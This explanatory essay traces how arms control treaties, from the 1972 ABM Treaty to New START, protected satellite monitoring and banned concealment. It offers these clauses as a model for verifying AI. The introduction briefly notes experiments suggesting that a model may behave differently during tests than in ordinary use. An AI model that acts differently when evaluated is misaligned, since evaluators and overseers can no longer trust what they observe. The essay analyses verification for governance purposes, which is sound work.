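# Non-interference with verification clauses in arms control treaties as a model for AI

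## What are non-interference clauses, and why did rivals agree to them?

A non-interference clause is an article of an arms control treaty that protects the tools each side uses to check on the other. Each government usually promises not to interfere with the other's monitoring equipment, for example by jamming a receiver or disabling a satellite, and not to hide from that equipment anything the treaty restricts. The second promise is called the concealment ban.

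The non-interference clause dates from 26 May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty covered defences that shoot down incoming missiles. Its main limit was two sites per country with at most 100 launchers at each, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *ABM Treaty*. The *Interim Agreement* roughly froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles on land and at sea for five years. Neither government gained the right to send inspectors into the other's territory. Instead, each side would count the other's launchers with its own satellites and sensors, and each promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or hide from them. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst at the Stimson Center, counts these as the first arms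 control agreements to protect monitoring satellites. Later US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties repeated the clause, up to New START in 2010.

People who want to govern artificial intelligence face a related difficulty. The company or body that trains an AI model, called its developer, controls access to it. Outsiders learn what the model can do, or tends to do, largely through tests called evaluations, and the developer has a large say in what the testers see. Some experiments also suggest that a model, unlike a missile, may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

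### Counting from the outside

Monitoring means collecting evidence about another country's conduct, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the country keeps its obligations. In 1972 the two delegations agreed that neither side would significantly enlarge its missile silos, and that "significantly" meant by more than 10 to 15 percent. An analyst who works out from photographs that a silo has grown by 12 percent has done monitoring. Deciding whether 12 percent breaks a limit of "10 to 15 percent" is verification, and cannot be done from photographs alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, treats the final judgement as political because leaders have to decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation and whether the violation matters.

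National technical means (NTM) are monitoring tools that a state owns and operates from outside the other side's territory, such as camera satellites, radars and radio receivers. The United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty, because they supply ordinary intelligence. Around 1970, American ground stations on the edge of the Soviet Union, together with ships and aircraft, also intercepted telemetry, the performance data that a missile broadcasts during a flight test.

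Camera satellites did most of the monitoring. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history that draws on declassified files of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO, the agency that ran American spy satellites), traces them back to August 1960, when the first successful CORONA satellite returned its film to Earth. CORONA's pictures covered large areas and showed buildings, submarines and aircraft without much detail. From 1963, GAMBIT satellites took closer pictures of selected sites. By 1968 American intelligence analysts were willing to report that the Soviet Union had started no new complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the past year, reasoning that CORONA would have photographed any that existed. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, called the photographic satellite the primary means of verification for SALT. NRO officers were less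 comfortable, and one wrote that the office's main concern was to moderate the "patent optimism" about verification in the government's studies.

Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an international body in Vienna, uses accounting, inspection and monitoring to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors enter a country with that country's consent and start from what it has declared. A satellite needs neither consent nor a declaration, but it cannot see inside buildings, and it belongs to a rival government with its own reasons to find fault. A state can hide something from a satellite by putting a roof over it, but to evade the IAEA it has to leave something out of its records or keep inspectors away from a room.

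### Why a ban on hiding supports the other limits

Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union agree on a launcher cap and nothing else. The United States can rely on the cap only as far as it can count Soviet launchers. If the Soviet Union could be hiding fifty or more, American planners have to allow for them, and they have less reason to keep to the cap themselves, even if the Soviet Union has hidden nothing.

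Interference with verification of one limit also weakens verification of the others. The same few satellites watched silos, submarines, missile defence sites and large radars, and the conclusions about all of them relied on the same reasoning as the 1968 report, that CORONA would have photographed anything that was there. If one side blocks the cameras or hides things from them, that reasoning fails, and the other side has to doubt all its counts, including those of weapons on which nobody has cheated.

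The submarine limits show how much could depend on small errors in counting. Under the *Interim Agreement*, the Soviet Union could have more than 740 launchers on modern nuclear submarines, up to 950, only if it dismantled older launchers in exchange. Soviet negotiators claimed 48 boats at sea or under construction. At sixteen launch tubes each, that made 768 launchers, 28 over the threshold. In June 1972 the Verification Panel, the committee under Henry Kissinger that handled the talks in Washington, tried to settle when the dismantling had to begin. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, Bruce Clarke of the CIA told the panel that between ten and thirteen of the boats might have twelve tubes instead of sixteen. That could lower the count by 40 to 52 launchers, more than the 28 at stake. Clarke's estimate depended on what American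 intelligence could learn about boats still in the shipyards, and a roof over the dock where they were being built would have made it much less certain. This is presumably why the American delegation had put on record, six days before the signing, that it considered the non-interference clause important for submarines being fitted out or in their berths.

The concealment ban also changes what an accuser has to show. If a treaty only caps launchers, a government that sees a large cover go up over a missile field has no complaint until it can show that there are extra launchers underneath, which the cover is there to prevent. With the ban, a cover that deliberately impedes verification is a violation even if there is nothing prohibited under it. (The 1972 text exempts existing construction practices, so a shed of a familiar kind might be lawful.) The accuser probably gives away less, too, because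 objecting to a cover reveals less about a satellite than describing what is under it. This matters because, as RAND analyst Robert Perry pointed out in *The Faces of Verification* (1977), a paper on the future of the SALT agreements, a government that alleges a violation has to disclose what it knows and may compromise the intelligence technique that found it.

The Congressional Research Service argues that a state that has to build or alter facilities to hide its weapons pays more for those weapons and may trust them less, which could deter it from cheating.

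None of this helps if the concealment goes unnoticed. Perry thought that American policy rested on three assumptions: that NTM could provide conclusive evidence of a violation, that the Soviet Union could not conceal an expansion long enough or well enough to threaten the strategic balance, and that Moscow believed both of these and so would make no serious effort to cheat. The third assumption more or less follows from the first two and fails if they do. He worried about weapons that need little site preparation, because cameras would have little to detect. He also doubted that late detection was much of a deterrent, since a state that had largely developed and partly deployed a new missile before being caught might be as well off as one that was never caught.

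The 1972 agreements mostly set no limits on weapons that satellites could not count reliably. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based ICBMs because they were hard to verify. The Soviet Union refused, and the American delegation settled for a unilateral statement that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The negotiators also put off any limit on MIRVs, missiles that release several warheads at separate targets, partly because of verification. American spy satellites dropped their film in capsules, and a satellite releasing capsules resembles a missile releasing warheads. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported in 1969 that his office had tried to define the difference. It considered the time and place of release, weight, atmospheric drag and propulsion, and found none of them distinctive enough for a verifiable ban.

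### What Moscow gained and what it refused

From 1946 to 1970, in Perry's account, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and Soviet negotiators usually replied that inspection before general disarmament was an excuse for espionage. The Soviet objection extended to satellites, and in 1960 a Soviet writer, G. Zhukov, declared in a Moscow journal that using them to gather intelligence was unlawful. But in July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites could replace inspectors in checking a ban on nuclear tests.

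The Soviet position had probably changed because the Soviet Union now had satellites of its own to lose. American notes on informal discussions at Helsinki in late 1970, quoted in The Space Review, attribute the position to a "desire to protect their own satellite capability". The same notes record an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with national means, and another that neither would deliberately conceal things in ways that departed from its established building practices. Both halves of the eventual clause were therefore under discussion about seventeen months before the signing.

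The clause also spared Moscow on-site inspections. Washington had already been moving towards a deal without them. By 1965 some American officials had concluded that satellites could verify a cap on launchers, and Paul Warnke of the Defense Department suggested as much in public in October 1967. From July 1968 the government was privately willing to accept a deal without close inspection. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection outright in 1970, and the idea was dropped. John Newhouse, whose history of the talks Perry quotes, thought the Soviet aversion was genuine but added that Moscow had little to gain from inspecting a country that hid so little. These are American readings of Soviet motives, so they deserve some caution, though the refusal itself is not in doubt.

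Washington had a more immediate worry after the Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970. The French press then reported interference with an American satellite. The NRO had no indication of this, but the reports alarmed NATO governments, which feared that an agreement might omit a specific promise of non-interference.

Neither government wanted to say in public what it was protecting. In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, had proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite system only for checking treaties, so that the secret satellites could stay secret. The US government did not adopt the proposal, and the agreements referred to "national technical means" instead. According to Perry, the Soviets added the word "technical". Even after the signing, American officials disagreed about whether to tell Congress that satellites would verify the agreements. At the June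 1972 meeting Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, saw no harm in it: "It's been a king without clothes for the last ten years." Lieutenant General Royal Allison answered that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted satellites kept out of the text and still did. Clarke also preferred silence, and the meeting ended with a request for position papers.

The 1972 language protected spy satellites without naming them, but it covered only means used in keeping with international law. The American delegation had wanted something firmer. It planned to read into the record a statement that the clause would require no change in current practices for using national technical means (NTM), and the Soviet delegation had agreed not to respond. On 2 February 1972 the Soviets changed their minds and said they would answer any such statement by saying that the article was adequate and needed no interpretation.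 American agencies then split. The Joint Chiefs wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, while the State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted no formal statement at all. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, saw a risk in saying nothing because the Soviet Union might one day challenge the satellites or the American listening posts in third countries.

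That risk was real, because Moscow also distinguished between permissible national means and espionage, though it never put the distinction into treaty language. Informally, Soviet representatives gave one example of espionage, the American U-2 flights over Soviet territory, but they never made clear whether they objected to the intrusion into their airspace or to the detail in the photographs. If they objected to the detail, a satellite with good enough cameras could in principle count as espionage and lose its protection. In Perry's account, the American delegation chose not to inquire too closely.

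## What do the treaty texts forbid, and what do they allow?

The two agreements of May 1972 contain the same verification clause, apart from the name of the agreement. It is Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) and Article V of the *Interim Agreement on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. It has three paragraphs:

- Each side uses its NTM "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".
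- Neither side interferes with the other's NTM when the other uses them in that manner.
- Neither side uses "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". This does not oblige either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

The Department of State (1972) explained the clause in a letter to the president on 10 June 1972, written for the two agreements' passage through Congress. Its only example of forbidden interference was interfering with an orbiting satellite that the other side used to verify the treaty. The department also claimed that the first paragraph required no changes in current operating practices for the systems that would serve as NTM. This was nearly the statement that the American delegation had hoped to make without a Soviet reply. Because the letter was between American officials, it did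 not need Soviet consent or bind the Soviet Union.

Four later agreements adopted the clause and changed it. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, but the two countries never ratified it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) eliminated both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1991, known as START I, cut long-range weapons to 6,000 warheads on each side under its counting rules. New START lowered the limit to 1,550 in 2010. For New START, this section follows the State Department's article-by-article analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

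| Agreement and article | What the concealment ban covers | Cover that stays lawful | Extra duties to show or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, Article XII (1972) | "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" | Current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices | None |
| Interim Agreement, Article V (1972) | Same wording | Same | None |
| SALT II, Article XV (1979, never ratified) | Same wording, with a definition of "deliberate"; also any shelter over a missile silo that impedes verification | Same, plus tests of devices that help warheads get past missile defences | No deliberate denial of telemetry where it impedes verification |
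| INF Treaty, Article XII (1987) | "concealment measures which impede verification" | Cover within deployment areas that goes with normal training, maintenance and operations, including environmental shelters | Display of certain missiles on request, six times a year |
| START I, Article IX (1991) | "concealment measures that impede verification", including at test ranges | Cover at missile bases and deployment areas; environmental shelters | Displays on request, seven times a year; open telemetry, with up to eleven exceptions a year |
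| New START, Article X (2010) | Concealment measures that impede verification, including at test ranges | Cover at missile bases; environmental shelters | Exchange of telemetry from up to five launches a year |

The ban on interference hardly changes from 1972 to 2010. The State Department's analysis of New START explains that a party may not "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere with" the other's NTM. None of the exemptions in the table applies to this ban. An army has everyday reasons to put a roof over a missile but very few to blind a foreign satellite, so the negotiators probably saw no need for exemptions.

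Interference can happen by accident, for instance if a new radar drowns out a receiver. The ABM Treaty referred "unintended interference" to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body for questions about compliance. The Department of State accordingly described Article XII as a ban on "intentional interference", although the article does not use the word "intentional".

Both promises protect only the verification of the treaty in question, so each side remained free to hide anything that the treaty did not limit. They also protect only NTM. When the INF Treaty and START I allowed inspectors from each side onto the other's territory, separate protocols set out what the inspectors could see.

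### From "deliberate" to "impede"

The 1972 text does not explain what has to be deliberate. Nearly every roof is deliberate in the sense that somebody decided to build it. The SALT II negotiators settled the point in an agreed statement, which defines deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification" by NTM. A cover therefore breaks the promise only if its owner put it up to get in the way of verification.

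Deliberate concealment is hard to prove from orbit. A satellite can photograph a cover, and analysts can show that they can no longer count what is under it. To show why the cover is there, a government needs other evidence, such as an intercepted conversation or a pattern of covers that has no innocent explanation. The accused government can usually offer an innocent explanation for the cover.

The INF Treaty dropped the word "deliberate", and START I and New START also left it out. Suppose a new canvas cover over a missile depot's loading bay stops the other side's analysts from counting what goes in. Under the 1972 wording, the two governments would argue about whether the canvas was there to keep off the snow. Under the INF wording, the cover's purpose does not matter. The cover impedes the count, and if the depot lies outside the deployment areas, the exemption for normal operations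 does not protect it.

One could object that "concealment" already implies a purpose. Somebody who parks a car in a garage does not normally "conceal" it, and on that reading "deliberate" was redundant all along, so that dropping it changed little. The exemptions count against this. The INF negotiators took the trouble to exempt "environmental shelters to protect missiles and launchers". If only purposeful hiding counted as concealment, a shelter against the weather would have needed no exemption. (They may have added it just to be safe, so this is evidence and not proof.)

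SALT II widened the Standing Consultative Commission's task to include "unintended impeding of verification". This separate category also suggests that only intended impeding is a violation. The INF Treaty created the Special Verification Commission, and START I created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, each with the general task of resolving questions about compliance. Neither mandate lists unintended impeding separately.

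The change began with SALT II, eight years before the INF Treaty. One of its common understandings banned any shelter over an ICBM silo that impeded verification, whatever the shelter's purpose, explicitly "in addition to" the ban on deliberate concealment. Silos are a special case because the treaty let each side enlarge a silo by at most 32 percent of its original internal volume, and a shelter would have hidden the digging. Silos also have lids, so they needed shelters less than most other things did.

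A test of effect makes the accuser's job easier, but it makes it harder for an honest government to know whether it is complying. Under the 1972 wording, a government that did not want to hide anything could be confident that it was complying, because it knew its own motives. Under the later wording, it also has to judge whether a cover impedes the other side's satellites, whose performance is kept secret from it. A government could therefore break the promise without meaning to or knowing that it had. This probably explains why the exemptions became so much more important once "deliberate" was removed.

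### Cover that remains lawful

A ban on everything that impedes verification, with no exemptions, would have put both sides in breach on the first day. Factories build missiles under roofs, crews repair launchers in sheds, and some missiles stay in closed canisters for their whole service lives. These practices hide restricted weapons from satellites, and neither government could have given them all up. The State Department's analysis of New START justifies the exemptions on the grounds that banning such practices "would disrupt normal operations". Daily breaches by both sides would also have made the clause useless for accusations, because an alarming new cover would have been one breach among thousands.

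The treaties also allowed some concealment to protect weapons from attack. A mobile missile survives an attack largely because the attacker does not know where it is. START I therefore let each side send its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers out from their bases in an "operational dispersal" as often and for as long as it liked, and suspend the other side's inspections during the dispersal. The treaty limited the number of weapons, and verifying that number did not require knowing where every weapon was at every moment.

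The three sets of exemptions draw the line differently. In 1972 the negotiators set the line at the date of signing, so each side could continue whatever it was already doing. Neither side had to tear down buildings, and analysts could check older photographs to see whether a type of shed was familiar. But the exemption favoured whichever side already hid more, and it gave little guidance on practices that changed gradually.

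SALT II repeated the exemption for "current" practices without giving a date, although its negotiators did give one for the limit on enlarging silos. There they specified that "original" dimensions meant those of 26 May 1972, or of the day the silo became operational if that was later. Because "current" had no such date, a government could argue that any kind of cover it had introduced between 1972 and 1979 was a current practice by the time of SALT II, and so was exempt.

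The INF Treaty allowed cover within a deployment area if it was part of normal training, maintenance and operations. A deployment area was a zone that the owner had declared to the other side. Until the missiles were eliminated, the treaty required intermediate-range missiles to be in such an area, at a declared support facility or in transit between them. In effect, a side could cover its missiles in places that the other side already knew about. American and Soviet inspectors could also visit the declared bases and facilities, with twenty inspections a year for the first three years, fifteen a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five.

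START I went further and exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" without requiring that they be normal or related to training. Read literally, the exemption would let a side drape netting over every launcher at a base. New START kept the exemption for bases and for environmental shelters, and the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) described the two treaties' exemptions as the same. They differ slightly, since the analysis sent to the Senate mentions only bases and START I also named deployment areas.

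The exemption does not extend to test ranges. SALT II, START I and New START all forbid a side to conceal which missile goes with which launcher during testing. Although far more weapons are at bases than at test ranges, concealment during testing could do more damage because of how the treaties counted weapons. Under SALT II, once a side had tested a launcher with multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles, even if it held a single-warhead missile. Under START I, the number of warheads assigned to a new type of missile could not be lower than a figure that depended on flight tests, which for most purposes was the largest number of warheads the type had carried in one test. One unobserved test could therefore make the count wrong for a whole class of weapons, while a net over a launcher at a base hid only that launcher.

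Counting rules also dealt with some concealment that no treaty could forbid. Nobody can see from outside whether a closed canister holds a missile. Under START I, each side had to treat a launch canister as full from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until its owner had fired or removed the missile. The INF Treaty had a similar rule for some canisters, unless the owner could prove to the other side's satisfaction that a canister was empty. Hiding a canister's contents was then pointless, because an empty one counted against the owner's limit just as a full one did.

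### Opening the roofs

If missiles can lawfully sit under a roof, the other side needs a way to check what is there. Cooperative measures are agreed steps the observed side takes to make itself easier to observe. SALT II mentioned them in connection with telling one kind of bomber from another by satellite, but left them to each side's discretion ("the Parties may take, as appropriate"). It also required the Soviet Union to alter 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft, a type closely related to one of its heavy bombers, in ways that were visible from outside and showed they could not serve as bombers.

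The INF Treaty turned cooperative measures into a duty that the other side could call on. The steps were as follows:

1. One side named a deployment base.
2. Within six hours of the request, the other side had to open the roofs of all the fixed launcher structures there, bring out every missile on its launcher and leave them in the open without concealment.
3. The roofs stayed open and the missiles stayed in place until twelve hours after the request had arrived.

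Each side could make six requests in a calendar year, and only one base at a time had to comply. Even if the owner used all six hours' notice, the missiles would be in view for another six hours. The requesting side could choose when to ask, presumably so that one of its satellites would pass overhead while the missiles were out. Six hours also left little time to move extra launchers off a base unnoticed.

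The duty applied only to bases for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, which the INF Treaty did not limit. The treaty does not give the reason, but other provisions suggest one. It let each side go on producing a permitted missile with a stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, and it placed permanent monitors at the gates of a plant that assembled such missiles, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union. A base for permitted road-mobile missiles would have been a good place to hide banned ones, so the negotiators probably wanted to be able to look there. The duty was to end when a treaty on long-range weapons came into force, or after three years at the latest.

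START I kept the measure in force for the life of the treaty and extended it to missiles on trains and to heavy bombers. The notice period grew to twelve hours and the display lasted until eighteen hours after the request, which again guaranteed six hours in the open. Each side could make seven requests a year, with no more than two for the same base or parking site. A request for road-mobile missiles could cover at most a tenth of the other side's deployed launchers. The displays were therefore samples, which the requesting side could compare with the owner's declared numbers for the same places. A side could not request a display during a dispersal, but afterwards it gained up to two extra requests to use within thirty days.

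The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation listed no such displays among the measures for New START. The measures it listed rely more on eighteen inspections a year, regular exchanges of data, and a unique number for every missile and bomber, which inspectors could check.

### Missile test data

Some SALT II limits covered properties that photographs of a base could not show. The treaty defined a "heavy" ICBM by its launch-weight and its throw-weight (roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them). The other side's best evidence about these weights came from the telemetry that missiles broadcast during flight tests. If the testing side encrypted the telemetry, the other side would lose that evidence.

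SALT II was a compromise on telemetry. Each side could transmit it however it liked, "including its encryption", but neither could engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever the denial impeded verification of the treaty. Encryption was therefore lawful for data unrelated to a treaty limit, such as the temperature of a component, and unlawful for data the other side needed to check one. To break the rule, a denial had to be deliberate and also had to impede verification. Later treaties would separate these two tests.

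The rule is hard to apply because the accuser cannot read the encrypted channel and so does not know whether it carries anything relevant. To make a convincing complaint, a government would have to name the data it was missing, which would give away its own intelligence methods, the problem Perry described. Washington and Moscow still quarreled over Soviet encryption, as the next section describes.

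START I listed specific forbidden acts, so the side monitoring a missile test no longer had to argue about whether a particular data channel mattered to the treaty. The testing side had to broadcast all measurements made on board the missile. It could not encrypt them, jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam that the other side's receivers would miss, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. After each test it also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast and data to help interpret them.

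As an exemption from the list, each side could encrypt or encapsulate data in up to eleven flight tests a year, with a test that used both methods counting twice. The treaty also deliberately let the testing side decide what to measure. That side could keep a quantity from the other side by not measuring it, but then its own engineers would not have the measurement either.

New START required much less. The two sides would, by mutual agreement, exchange telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year. Its central limits were on deployed warheads, launchers and bombers, and inspectors could count the warheads on individual missiles, so verifying it probably depended less on flight-test data than verifying SALT II did.

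### Does the clause exist only between two countries?

All six agreements in the table are between Washington and Moscow, and a wider count suggests that this is typical. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses against interference with NTM and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. If the database records at most one clause of each kind per treaty, at least three treaties banned interference with NTM without banning concealment.

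Their explanation is that NTM belong to individual governments, and that the clauses made it lawful for two rivals to use them to watch each other. Multilateral treaties more often create or borrow an organisation to do the checking. In the same data, 47.4 percent of the multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution, compared with 4.9 percent of the bilateral ones. A country without spy satellites gains little directly from a promise to protect them, and much more from inspectors who report to everybody.

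The word "all" is probably too strong for arms control as a whole. Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, appears to ban both interference and concealment. Article IV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is open to every state, also appears to forbid interference with NTM, while letting states protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. Both treaties date from years the database covers, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not list their 33 treaties, so the database may omit these two or file their provisions under another heading.

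If the two treaties do contain the clauses, the pattern is weaker but does not disappear. The European treaty had many signatories, but it was in substance a bargain between two alliances, each led by a country with satellites, so it resembles the bilateral agreements more than its membership suggests. The test ban fits the Uppsala finding less well, because many of its members own no such satellites. It would also weaken the conclusion Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw from their count, that a multilateral AI treaty which did not obstruct NTM would be novel, because negotiators would have at least one precedent for the ban on interference, though not for the ban on concealment.

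## What happened when one side accused the other of hiding weapons?

The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), where a few American and Soviet officials met confidentially, normally twice a year, to discuss doubts about compliance with both 1972 agreements. American minutes of a two-day meeting at the Soviet mission in Geneva, *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), were classified secret, and the CIA released them only in 2003.

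Before the United States could raise a complaint with Moscow, a working group under the National Security Council compared the intelligence with the treaty text, and the president decided whether to go ahead.

### Canvas over the shipyards

In February 1978 the State Department gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a summary of the complaints it had raised so far. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quotes the summary at length and attacks it, so the paper contains both the official case and the critics' case.

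According to the State Department, Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programmes "increased substantially" during 1974. Critics charged that the Soviet Union had put canvas and planking over large parts of the yard at Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, where it assembled and refitted missile submarines, and had done much the same at Khabarovsk in Siberia. The American delegation had singled out the case of submarines being fitted out six days before the signing in 1972.

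Moscow replied that covering work areas had been standard practice since long before the agreements. If so, the exemption for current construction practices allowed it. American analysts could in principle have checked Moscow's claim against older photographs of the yards, but Heritage quotes no such comparison from the State Department.

The State Department accepted that none of the covers had prevented verification, and complained only that they could impede it later if the practice kept spreading. American officials raised this with the Soviets, and by early 1975 analysts had concluded that the practice was no longer spreading. Heritage asked whether this meant that the existing covers had stayed in place, and they may well have.

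In early 1977 American satellites found a large net over a missile silo that the Soviet Union was converting at a test range, presumably Plesetsk. The United States argued that the net could hide work to enlarge the silo. Soviet negotiators answered that the *Interim Agreement* did not apply to the work, and then the net came down.

From 1973 the US Air Force put prefabricated shelters over the silos of its Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM force, while crews strengthened the silos. Soviet officials similarly complained that this was deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters kept out the weather, but it later made them smaller, by about half by its own account. The Soviet objection was reasonable, because a shelter over an open silo hides the same digging as a net does. SALT II then banned any silo shelter that impeded verification, which dealt with both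 complaints.

The SCC also handled cases that did not involve covers. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was digging some 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design. Moscow said they were launch control centres, and Washington accepted this in early 1977 after two years of discussion. In another case, before the Americans had raised the issue, Soviet officials admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed not to start sea trials of any more missile submarines until the work was done, and the State Department later confirmed that they had kept this agreement.

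Heritage's best point against the SCC is that a complaint could come after a practice had already served its purpose, so that stopping it was little loss to the other side. American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was testing an air defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty forbade. The activity stopped soon after Washington formally complained, but according to Heritage's intelligence sources, the Soviets had by then run more than a dozen tests, enough to collect the data they wanted. Heritage suspected the same of the net. The public evidence is not enough to tell how often this happened.

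In 1975 American analysts thought that the Soviet Union might have interfered with US satellites directly, by dazzling their infrared sensors with lasers. The State Department concluded that large fires along broken gas pipelines had caused the readings and that monitoring had not suffered. Heritage cited the trade magazine *Aviation Week and Space Technology*, which reported that the energy levels were 10 to 1,000 times those of a missile launch or a natural fire, and that weather satellite images from the same period showed no natural source. If the magazine was right, this was a worse breach than covering weapons with a roof. But the US government declined to allege a breach, and outsiders could not check either account.

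### Encrypted missile tests

Telemetry was harder to argue about than canvas. A device on board a missile measures its acceleration, which is roughly the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass, so an analyst who knows the thrust can estimate the mass. For example, a thrust of 200 kilonewtons and an acceleration of 50 metres per second squared imply a mass of four tonnes. Near the end of a burn, most of the fuel has gone, so the mass is little more than that of the empty stage and whatever sits on top of it. Comparing readings from before and after the stages separate helps an analyst estimate the throw-weight, which SALT II limited. Without the acceleration data, the estimate is much worse.

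Before SALT II, the United States had complained in the SCC about encryption. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report from the time, describes a further case in December 1978, when the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of the SS-18, its heaviest ICBM, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was negotiating over SALT. The compromise in SALT II banned only some encryption and did not list the data that had to stay readable. The Congressional Research Service points out that, in practice, the testing country decided which data to encrypt.

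Suppose that the Soviet Union encrypts 41 channels of data, that the United States needs only the acceleration channel to check a limit, and that the treaty permits Moscow to encrypt the other forty. American officials then have three options, all of them bad:

- They can name the acceleration channel. That tells Moscow which reading the American estimate depends on, and suggests that the Americans either do not need the others or can get the information elsewhere. Soviet engineers then know what to protect in the next test.
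- They can complain without naming anything, and Moscow can reply that the encrypted data have nothing to do with the treaty.
- They can object to all 41 channels, which hides their interest but also objects to forty lawful acts.

Soviet officials seem to have understood that a detailed accusation would reveal what the accuser could detect. By the American account, when US representatives in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) objected to encryption during a test of the SS-25, a new mobile ICBM, a Soviet commissioner denied the charge. He added that neither side had strict obligations under the unratified SALT II treaty, then asked the Americans which parameters they were missing. An innocent government would naturally ask this, but it was also the best way for a guilty one to learn what American receivers could pick up.

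Public accusations could leak the same information. Heritage repeated a claim, which it traced to a *Reader's Digest* article by the former defence secretary Melvin Laird, that American analysts had decoded telemetry from the SS-20, a Soviet intermediate-range missile. The data supposedly showed that the missile carried about 2,000 pounds of ballast, which the Soviet Union could replace with fuel to reach intercontinental range. If this was true, the article had revealed to Moscow that American analysts could break its code. The State Department's 1978 summary cleared the Soviet Union of using encryption to obstruct verification.

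Later in the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* went further, claiming that Moscow had begun to jam American satellites after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and had timed the jamming to coincide with missile tests. Heritage attributed this to intelligence experts and used it to argue for finishing an American anti-satellite weapon, so the claim needs better support.

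START I avoided the dilemma by banning nearly all encryption of test data, so that encryption itself was a breach. Each side also handed over its tapes after a test, so a government no longer had to reveal how much it had intercepted.

By 2010 Russia wanted to drop the arrangement. It was testing new missiles while the United States occasionally tested old ones, so Russian negotiators argued that openness would hurt Russia more. The Congressional Research Service reports that the two sides began to settle the dispute in January 2010, when National Security Adviser James Jones and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman Admiral Mike Mullen went to Moscow. The United States gave up the general ban on encryption, and Russia accepted a small annual exchange of recordings.

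Under New START, each side chose which of its previous year's launches to share telemetry from, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010). A government could therefore withhold data from its most interesting test, and a missile could have looked much more ordinary than it was. But the State Department also maintained that none of the treaty's limits needed telemetry to verify them, because the treaty did not cap throw-weight or restrict new types of missile. New START removed the dilemma by dropping the limits that had caused it, and the two sides exchanged telemetry for the sake of openness.

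### The 9M729

The accusation over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was different, because Russia seems to have hidden the purpose of its tests more than the tests themselves. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, but it allowed a side to test a missile over such distances from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft.

In late 2018, Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had used this exception. According to his statement, published by his office as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a missile that it had tested at forbidden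 ranges and could fire from a truck. Coats added that Russia was developing similar but permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and probably expected them to provide cover.

The accusation depends on the claim that both launchers fired the same missile. If a naval missile made the long flights, Russia had done nothing wrong. Coats did not explain how American intelligence had concluded that the missiles were the same. He said Russia refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher flights.

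American officials raised the matter privately from 2013 and publicly in July 2014, without naming the missile. As with telemetry, sharing evidence risked revealing how it was collected, and Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information to work out how the United States had detected the violation. Washington released details in stages, and by 2018 it had given Moscow the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Disclosure had some effect, since Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until the United States published its Russian designation in late 2017.

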